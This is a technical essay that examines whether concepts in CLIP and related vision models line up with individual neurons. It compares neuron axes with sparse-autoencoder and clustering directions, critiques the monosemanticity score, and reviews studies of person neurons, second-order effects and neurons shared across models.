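Random directions are a weak baseline for judging neuron axes. Researchers looking for a particular concept can choose a much better direction, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a direction for gender, as Elhage and colleagues suggest for word embeddings. An algorithm can also search for directions without anyone specifying in advance what they should represent.

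Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 with 256 other directions. To find these directions, they used K-means to sort the layer's activations into 256 clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. For each neuron or direction, they took the five pictures with the highest activation and calculated their average similarity, using a network that estimates visual similarity. The cluster directions scored higher than both the neurons and the directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder.

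They also automated Zimmermann and colleagues' test, in which people predicted which of two pictures activates a neuron more. The cluster directions were more predictable than the neurons, even for pictures with middling activations. Their advantage was largest when the program measured similarity by colour and smallest when it measured similarity by kind of object. The result is therefore less relevant to person neurons, which respond to one subject in pictures that look quite different.

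In untrained networks, the clusters also beat the neurons. K-means groups pictures that produce similar activity, and even a network with random weights responds similarly to similar pictures. Part of the clusters' advantage must therefore come from the clustering rather than from learned concepts.

Klindt and colleagues also summed the activity of every pair of neurons in the layer. The images that most activated each sum were usually less coherent than those for the better neuron of the pair, but for a sizable fraction of pairs they were more coherent. Neurons that already scored well improved least when paired. This suggests that some axes are already close to a meaningful direction, while others become meaningful only in combination.

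Brain recordings gave similar results. In data from 449 sites in monkey visual cortex, clusters for faces, round objects and written characters were more coherent than single sites. This is compatible with Khosla and colleagues' finding that the brain has preferred axes, because they tested whether those axes are arbitrary, while Klindt and colleagues tested whether some other directions are better.

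### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most popular way to search for directions today is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activity x and computes a strength for each entry i in its dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

It then tries to rebuild the activity as a sum of directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts the vectors w_i and d_i and the constants b_i and b to minimise

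‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises using many entries at once. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and larger errors. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the K strongest entries, for a fixed K.

A layer with two neurons and three concepts shows why this can help. Suppose the concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the autoencoder has learned these as its dictionary, with w_i = d_i and no constants. If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the layer's state is (−1, 1.73). Both coordinates are active, so neither identifies the concept on its own. The dot products with the three directions are about −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 2 and 0, so only the second dictionary feature is active, at the correct strength. The dictionary can separate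 concepts in superposition because it can have more entries than the layer has neurons.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team trained the dictionaries only on text. Others respond to famous people. A direction that is not a single neuron can therefore respond to one subject in both text and pictures, the property that made CLIP's multimodal neurons famous.

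About 65% of the entries in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million pieces of text. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including duplicate features and features that change when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start. This instability matters here because a model's neurons are fixed, while its dictionary depends on choices that researchers make afterwards.

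### Dictionary features against CLIP's coordinates

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared neuron axes with other directions in a large transformer version of CLIP. They trained dictionaries on the class token at four places in the residual stream and on the final image embedding. The dictionaries had from 1 to 64 times as many entries as the original vector had coordinates.

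They call their measure the monosemanticity score. Let a_n be the activation of a neuron or dictionary feature on picture n, rescaled so that the lowest value in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1. Let s_nm be the similarity of pictures n and m, measured as the cosine between their vectors in a separate image encoder. The score is

MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where both sums run over all pairs of different pictures. It is the average similarity of the pairs, and pairs count for more if both pictures activate the feature strongly. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but scores near 1 are possible only with division by the total weight, as here.)

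To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people the 16 top pictures for each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They asked 1,000 questions and collected three answers to each. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, and above 90% when they were furthest apart.

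Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2 as the separate encoder. They repeated the test with a smaller CLIP model in that role.

| Encoder that judges similarity | Raw coordinates, average | Raw coordinates, best | Dictionary features, average | Dictionary features, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.23 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 to 0.63 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

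The ranges cover the different layers, dictionary sizes and two types of autoencoder. The best scores favour large dictionaries, because adding candidates can raise the best score but can't lower it, and a feature that responds to only two near-identical pictures would score close to 1. The averages are a better guide, but much less impressive. Still, in the final embedding, about 90% of the features scored higher than the raw coordinates, even in a dictionary with no more features than the embedding has coordinates.

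The team also changed individual features while the vision-language model LLaVA was using the CLIP encoder. When they raised a feature for pencils and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote one about pencils. They then raised each of 1,000 features while asking LLaVA to describe a blank white picture in one word. The average similarity between LLaVA's word and the feature's top pictures was 0.212 without the intervention and 0.259 with it. Randomly paired pictures and names score 0.185, and correctly paired ones score 0.283. Dictionary features can clearly influence the output, but the team compared them with no intervention instead of with raw coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show which are better for steering.

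### What the raw axes were

Pach and colleagues use "neuron" for coordinates of the residual stream and the final embedding, whose axes have no special role in the architecture. Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word for axes that do. Since Godfrey and colleagues found no advantage for the axes of similar layers, the raw coordinates are probably little better than random directions. The study by Pach and colleagues therefore mainly compares learned directions with arbitrary ones. It provides little evidence about the neurons in the transformer's MLPs, and even less about the ReLU neurons that Goh and colleagues studied in the ResNets.

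The scores of the raw coordinates also look suspicious, because the best and the worst both scored 0.01 with DINOv2 measuring image similarity. In the residual stream and the embedding, a typical coordinate is positive on some pictures and negative on others, with most values near the middle of its range. After rescaling, an average picture has an activation of roughly 0.5, so every pair of pictures gets a substantial weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of all pairs in the collection, which is the same for every coordinate.

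Suppose a collection has 100 pictures, ten of which show parrots. Any two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations. A dictionary feature with activation 1 for the parrots and 0 for everything else scores 0.8. A raw coordinate with activation 1 for the parrots, 0 for one other picture and 0.5 for the remaining 89 scores 0.02, because the parrot pairs make up only about 3% of the total weight. Yet both have the same ten top pictures, and a ReLU with a suitable threshold would turn the raw coordinate into the dictionary feature.

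The raw coordinates may well be mixed. Pach and colleagues show one that responds to both mobile phones and rulers, as we would expect from an arbitrary axis. But a score of 0.01 doesn't measure how mixed they are. The same effect explains why the gap looks smaller with CLIP as the judge. CLIP's vectors for pairs of pictures apparently have an average cosine of about 0.48, which raises every coordinate's score.

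The score weights all pictures because it is hard to choose a number of top pictures that suits every feature. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that for a rarely active feature, most of the pictures above a threshold can lie just above it, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove many pictures. A compromise would be to subtract a threshold from each raw coordinate before scoring it, and to check that the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. ReLU neurons would need less adjustment, since they are already zero for many pictures.

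### A score that penalises multimodal neurons

The monosemanticity score rewards pictures that look alike, whereas a multimodal neuron is remarkable because it responds to pictures that don't. Suppose a neuron responds equally to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his written name. Let the similarity be 0.7 within each kind of picture and 0.05 between kinds. If the collection contains many pictures of each kind, a third of the pairs are within a kind, and the score is about

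(1/3) × 0.7 + (2/3) × 0.05 = 0.27

A neuron that responds only to the photographs would score 0.7. The score would therefore rank a simple detector of red and blue costumes far above the neuron that made Goh and colleagues' study famous. Using DINOv2 would make the famous neuron's score especially low, because DINOv2 never learned from captions to associate a drawing with a name.

Using CLIP as the judge may not solve this. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for a printed word and for a photograph of its subject have only a little in common. Judging CLIP's features by CLIP's own measure of similarity would also be partly circular. The user study has the same bias, because participants judged which pictures looked more similar. For person neurons, it would be better to test whether all the pictures concern the same person, and a fair score would group pictures by subject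 before looking at any activations.

The same problem could lead to a wrong conclusion about dictionaries. A large dictionary might have one feature for photographs of Spider-Man, one for drawings of him and one for his name. Each would get a high score, but none would respond to all three. Whether such splitting is an improvement depends on whether CLIP's later computations treat the three kinds of picture as the same thing, which the score doesn't measure.

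### Why axes can beat random directions and still lose

Suppose a concept's direction in CLIP's ReLU layer is 0.8 times one neuron's axis plus 0.6 times another's. The first neuron's axis has a cosine of 0.8 with the concept, so that neuron will look fairly selective. A random direction among 2,560 neurons will typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the concept, so it will look like noise. A direction fitted to the data by an algorithm might reach 0.95. Two compatible explanations can apply here. The ReLU can explain why the neuron matches the concept so much better than the random direction does, and superposition can explain why the concept is not exactly on the neuron's axis.

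Learned directions also have an unfair advantage, because an algorithm that can choose any direction can also choose the neuron axes. The best direction by a given measure is therefore always at least as good as the best neuron. A dictionary with more entries than neurons can also give separate directions to concepts that would have to share an axis. A well-trained dictionary should score higher than the neurons, so the size of the gap and how much of CLIP's activity the dictionary fails to account for matter more than which scores higher. In Pach and colleagues' main experiments, the dictionaries accounted for 64% to 79% of the variation in CLIP's activity, while the neurons of a layer account for all of it by definition. When the team allowed only one active feature per picture, the average score rose to 0.37, but the dictionary accounted for only 31% of the variation.

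A more informative comparison would be to train a dictionary on the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet and look at each entry's weights on the neurons. If most entries had one weight near 1 and the rest near 0, the dictionary would have rediscovered the neurons, and studying neurons one at a time would miss little. If entries had two or three large weights, that would fit the emotion equations and the small ImageNet classifier. If the weights were spread over hundreds of neurons, the person neurons would be exceptions in a layer that mostly stores concepts along other directions.

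## Whether such neurons persist in transformers and larger models

Goh and colleagues did most of their work on RN50x4, a ResNet that is small by current standards. Many later image-text models use transformers, in which a neuron affects the output less directly. If multimodal neurons exist only in a few ResNets from 2021, they provide little evidence about how models store concepts in general.

### Neurons that recur among the ResNets

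The survey of neuron families covered four CLIP models. Neurons for Australia and Donald Trump appeared in every model, while a neuron for the United Kingdom appeared in only some. Frequency in the training data doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Goh and colleagues suggest that a place is less likely to get its own neuron if it belongs to a larger natural grouping. A model can group the United Kingdom with the rest of Europe, but Australia is both a country and a continent. Africa also fits this idea. RN50x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa, while some other models seem to have one for the whole continent. These are only a few cases, and the researchers proposed the explanation after observing them.

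The recurrence of similar neurons across models is some evidence that concepts line up with neuron axes, because models with arbitrary axes would be unlikely to share an Australia neuron. This evidence is weaker because the team recognised the neurons by eye and the models had learned from similar data. The captioning version of CLIP also had similar features, but there is less evidence for the largest ResNets, because feature visualization worked badly on them.

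### How a transformer neuron reaches the output

A neuron in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet is one attention step away from the image vector. In a transformer, a neuron adds its fixed vector to the residual stream at some patch, and many layers may follow. Gandelsman and colleagues studied the transformer case in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a 12-layer CLIP model.

A neuron can also write straight to the class token, which becomes the output. These direct contributions are nearly the same for every picture, so they can't do much to tell pictures apart. The researchers therefore followed a longer path, in which a neuron writes to the patches and later attention heads carry the result to the class token. They call this the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron n and picture I, it is

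φ_n(I) = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i (p_i a_i^{l,h}) · (P W^{l,h} w_n)

The index l runs over the later layers, h over their heads, and i over the patches and the class token. The neuron's activation at position i is p_i, and a_i^{l,h} is the class token's attention to that position. w_n is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, W^{l,h} is the head's matrix, and P maps the result into the joint embedding. Only the first bracket depends on the image.

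Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at one patch and 0 everywhere else. A later head that gives this patch an attention weight of 0.5 adds 2 times its fixed vector for that neuron to the output. Another head, with a weight of 0.1, adds 0.4 times a different fixed vector. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out how a neuron can change where later heads attend and how active later neurons are.

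Second-order effects mattered most in layers 8 to 10. In a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, removing them did relatively less damage, and the damage was spread over more layers.

### Rare effects along roughly one direction

To test how often a neuron matters, the researchers kept its second-order effect only for the pictures on which that effect was largest and replaced it with its average for the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. When they instead replaced only each neuron's 100 largest effects with the average, accuracy fell considerably. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures.

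This seems to conflict with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the images that activate a neuron most account for little of its total effect, but the two studies measured different things. Many small effects can add up to a large total without often changing which class the model predicts.

Gandelsman and colleagues also counted the active neurons in layer 9 for a few example pictures and found between 29 and 59. These low counts are weak evidence of a sparse code because they largely follow from how "active" was defined. A neuron counted as active if its effect was above the 98th percentile for ImageNet pictures, so an average picture must activate about 2% of the layer's roughly 3,000 neurons, or 60. The word that best described each example picture came from only one or two of the active neurons, which is better evidence of a sparse code.

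The 12 heads in each later layer could in principle send a neuron's effect in many different directions. To test this, the researchers took each neuron's largest second-order effects and found the direction along which they varied most. In layer 9, this direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance. For the neurons' indirect effects, which include every path to the output, it accounted for only 11.0%. Although the direction captured less than half the variance in second-order effects, replacing each of those effects with its average plus its component along this direction barely reduced accuracy, which shows that ImageNet classification depends little on the other directions.

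### What the directions mean

Because a neuron's direction lies in the joint embedding, it can be compared with captions. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction r_n as a weighted sum of text vectors,

r_n ≈ Σ_j γ_j t_j

where only a few of the weights γ_j are non-zero. An algorithm chose the texts from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. For one neuron, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". For another, they were "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" and "cosmopolitan".

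Gandelsman and colleagues describe the neurons as polysemantic, responding to concepts that are often unrelated. Some of the neurons' word lists look more like the topics that Goh and colleagues describe. A neuron with the words "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent" could respond to winter. Other lists, such as "governance", "gravel" and "conserve", are harder to interpret as a single topic.

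Four words also leave out much of what a neuron does, although a short list is easier to understand. Classification approached its original accuracy only when the researchers used 128 texts per neuron. With that many texts, chosen from tens of thousands, the algorithm could probably approximate most directions in CLIP's embedding fairly well, including meaningless ones. The accuracy of the long lists therefore doesn't show that a neuron has a clear meaning. Running the same algorithm on random directions would show how much of its success is due to the neurons.

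### Redundancy and self-repair

Silencing one neuron in a transformer may have little effect even if the model uses it. One reason is redundancy, where other neurons carry the same information. Suppose four neurons each add 3 to the score for "dog", and the next-best class scores 5. Silencing any one of them lowers the score from 12 to 9, and "dog" still wins. Each neuron looks unnecessary when tested alone, but silencing three of them would change the answer.

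Switching off a neuron can also understate its contribution because of self-repair, in which later parts of the network change their output to compensate. If the neuron normally adds 3 to the dog's score, and a later layer adds 2 when the neuron is switched off, the score falls by only 1.

CLIP seems to repair itself. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out all the neurons in a layer, accuracy fell less than when they averaged out only the second-order effects, even though the first change cuts more paths to the output. The natural explanation is that later layers could compensate for the missing neurons but not for the missing second-order effects. Some of the difference may instead arise because cutting a single path creates a mixture of activity that never occurs in normal use, which could itself reduce accuracy. Both experiments also averaged out a whole layer at once, so they don't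 measure how well CLIP compensates for the loss of one neuron.

Self-repair should be a smaller problem for the Trump neuron in RN50x4, because no other neurons come after it and only the attention pooling could adjust. Redundancy is still possible. If silencing a supposed person neuron in a transformer changed nothing, a researcher would need to measure the neuron's second-order effect, or silence it together with similar neurons, before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

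### Fooling CLIP with concepts that share a neuron

If a neuron represents two unrelated things, adding one of them to a picture might make CLIP detect the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to make misleading pictures without altering individual pixels. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, for example, they found the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions were closest to the difference between the captions for "dog" and "deer". They took 25 words from those neurons' word lists, choosing the ones that contributed most towards "deer" but leaving out its synonyms. A language model wrote descriptions that combined these words with a dog, and an image generator made pictures from the descriptions.

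The experiment generated 100 pictures per task, repeated each task three times, and removed pictures that lacked the right object or contained the wrong one. It also tested words from random neurons, words from the neurons' indirect effects, and words whose text vectors were closest to the difference between the captions' vectors.

| Pictures of | Misclassified as | Words from second-order effects | Words from indirect effects | Words closest to the caption difference | Words from random neurons |
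|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | Automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dogs | Deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Birds | Frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ships | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ships | Automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The numbers are successes out of 100, averaged over the three runs. The rates are low compared with those of typographic attacks, and the lead for birds and frogs is within the variation between runs. Still, the second-order effects gave the best words in every task.

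This is better evidence that neurons are useful than the attack words Goh and colleagues found, because it compares the neurons' word lists with a direct search. The words closest to the caption difference do not necessarily work best, even though that difference decides the classification, because pictures of the things they name can move the image vector in a different direction. The neurons' word lists may do better because they start from what happens inside the image encoder.

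However, the attack combines 100 neurons, so it doesn't show that any one of them is important. The comparison with random neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters, but directions from a rotated layer or a dictionary might have worked as well. The instructions to the language model also allowed signs with words on them, so a few of the successes may have been typographic attacks.

Neurons can also help locate objects. When the researchers averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons closest to a class name, the averaged map correctly marked 78.1% of pixels as object or background, slightly more than the 76.5% for an earlier method based on attention heads.

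### Tests with people

Goh and colleagues relied on their own judgments of CLIP's neurons. In the largest test with outside participants, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict which of two pictures activates a unit more. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two of them, a ResNet-50 and a transformer, were trained like CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures.

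Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in CLIP-trained models, and those in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than GoogLeNet's. Rarely active units were no easier to interpret than others, which is another reason to be cautious about the 2% figure for CLIP's transformer neurons.

The study hardly tests person neurons. The researchers chose 84 units per model by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Because the models have dozens of layers, perhaps one or two units per model would come from the layer where Goh and colleagues found person neurons. The pictures came from ImageNet, which has few celebrities and little writing. If the Spider-Man neuron had been in the sample, its top pictures might well have been ordinary spiders. Participants could then have predicted its responses without learning that it responds to a comic-book hero.

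Averaging interpretability over all layers can also hide changes in individual layers. In the two CLIP models, later layers were more interpretable than earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and earlier ones less so.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They repeated it with two of the models but replaced the pictures that activate a unit most with pictures from the middle of its range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, apparently because they could rule out the wrong answer using the pictures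 that activate the unit least. In the original test, participants had scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline.

Colin and colleagues used tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating options. Some participants saw pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps of where it is active, and then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in their own words. The study compared six transformers using 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled categories scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3, a transformer of the same size, scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 scored about 71. The descriptions gave similar results. A model's accuracy on standard vision tasks did not predict how interpretable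 its features were, but features confined to small areas of a picture tended to score better.

These scores are for dictionary features, not neurons, so they don't show whether SigLIP has neurons like those in CLIP's ResNets. The choice of features may also favour the model trained on labels, because Colin and colleagues picked those that mattered most for recognising ImageNet categories. A feature for a topic may have no single place in a picture. A neuron for Christmas might respond to the lights, the tree and the snow together, which would make its topic easy to name even though it would be hard to point to in the picture.

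### Mixed units on simple shapes

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for selective units in the large CLIP transformer ViT-L/14 using 500 pictures of coloured shapes. They found the 30 pictures that most activated each unit and counted how often each of five shapes, six colours and five positions appeared in them. They classed a unit as selective if its top pictures shared only a few of these properties. Even the selective units often responded to a mix of properties, such as one in layer 16 that responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

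They also measured how often pairs of properties shared selective units. Pairs that shared more units tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output and to be confused more often. They think this could help explain why CLIP has trouble telling which colour belongs to which object, but they describe the correlation as weak.

The researchers present the mixed units as proof of superposition, but concepts that aren't aligned with the axes would also produce mixed units. The concepts here are almost certainly not aligned, because the researchers read the 1,024 outputs of each MLP, after the second matrix, and not the neurons just after the GELU. The axes of those outputs are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. The MLP's actual neurons might be much less mixed or just as mixed.

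### The missing search for people

Nobody seems to have published a search for person neurons in SigLIP or any other newer contrastive model. Recent work on individual units in CLIP has mostly dealt with simpler subjects. Arias and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to colours, and Bu and Gandelsman split neurons by attention head to find finer meanings such as clothing with butterflies on it.

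Two results make it likely that newer models also bring together different kinds of picture of one subject. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a dictionary feature in SigLIP that responds both to star shapes and to the word "star", or even to some of its letters, on signs and bottle caps. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites work by Ghiasi and others that found CLIP features for death and for music, which were active for pictures that looked nothing alike. However, the star feature is a learned direction that could be spread over many neurons.

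### Neurons that turn pictures into words

CLIP trains its image and text encoders together. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, asked whether neurons can connect pictures with words in a model whose two halves were trained separately. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, and BEIT, an image encoder trained only on pictures. A single matrix, trained on captioned pictures while both models stayed fixed, converted BEIT's output into input for GPT-J, which could then write captions.

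The translation from picture to words seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the matrix. To check whether the matrix already turned each patch of a picture into a suitable word, the researchers found the words closest to each patch's vector. These matched the picture no better than the words closest to random vectors did. They scored 19.17 on a standard measure of how well text fits a picture, and the words for random vectors scored 19.22.

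To find the neurons responsible, the researchers took the first noun in each caption and multiplied each neuron's activity by the rate at which the noun's score changes with that activity. A high value means the neuron is both active and influential. They then checked which words each high-value neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 is active on horses in pictures and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". They set aside about half the high-value neurons because these promoted mostly word fragments or punctuation.

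Schwettmann and colleagues also silenced the neurons in order of their scores. Silencing 6,400 of them lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while silencing as many random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. This kind of control is missing for CLIP's person neurons. It shows that GPT-J relies on the chosen neurons as a group, but 6,400 is about 1.4% of the model's neurons, and they were chosen separately for each caption. The need to silence thousands suggests that the model doesn't rely on a single neuron for a noun such as "horse".

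These neurons are also multimodal in a different sense from CLIP's, because they are active for a picture and promote a related word. The researchers didn't test whether they respond to drawings or to pictures of written names. Later work found similar neurons in vision-language models that people use. According to *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023), such neurons in LLaVA are active mainly on the part of a picture that shows the object whose name they promote. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond mostly to pictures, others mostly to text, and some to both, including one for doughnuts.

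The closest recent evidence about people comes from attempts to make such models forget them. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on facts about 60 invented people, each with 24 pictures, then tested several ways to make the models forget five of them. One method prunes the neurons that matter most for the people to be forgotten and least for the others. After pruning, all three models still answered direct questions about those five people correctly 98.57% of the time, the same as before.

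Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of a person is distributed over many neurons. They may be right, but the pruning also left the answers about the other 55 people unchanged, so it may have removed too little to matter. A method that changed more of the network cut correct answers about the five people to 14.29% in the largest model, but it also cut correct answers about the others from 100% to 64.03%. The people were also invented and appeared in a short round of extra training, which makes them a poor stand-in for Donald Trump, who was constantly in the news when OpenAI collected CLIP's data.

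### Neurons that different models share

Another way to test persistence is to look for matching neurons in models that have little in common. Dravid and colleagues did this in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) with eight vision models, including a CLIP ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained on labels, models trained on pictures alone, and three image generators. They gave the models the same pictures and measured how strongly each pair of neurons correlated across all positions in all pictures. They counted two neurons as a match if each was among the five neurons most correlated with the other.

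Each dataset typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, most of them parts of objects, outlines or colours. For pictures of people holding a fish, they included the person's head, hand and shirt, and the fish. None was a particular person, which is unsurprising because a concept had to appear even in models trained without captions. Their training did not require them to connect a face with a name. Some neurons therefore recur across very different kinds of training, but they represent much simpler concepts than CLIP's famous neurons do.

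*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the search to transformers with up to 5 billion parameters for vision, including OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP models. The researchers compared the MLP neurons of each model with those of an image generator of similar size. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons x according to

R = c·xᵅ

where α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about five times as many shared ones, but their share of the total falls to about a third of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. As models grew, the shared neurons also became more selective, while the rest stayed mixed.

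This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. If the clearest neurons make up a smaller share of the network as it grows, a random sample will contain fewer of them, and the average can stay flat even as the best neurons improve. The models in the 2023 test were also small, with at most 89 million parameters.

The researchers explain the trend with a model in which there are too few neurons for every feature to have its own. Features that do more to reduce the training loss get a neuron almost to themselves, and the others share. This fits Goh and colleagues' impression that the people with their own neurons are those who appear often and provoke strong reactions. If the same rule applies to people, a larger CLIP should have separate neurons for more of them, even though a larger share of its neurons would be mixed. The matching method can't test this prediction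 because the generators were trained to draw ImageNet's categories. A Trump neuron in OpenCLIP would have no match in them and would be counted as not shared between models.
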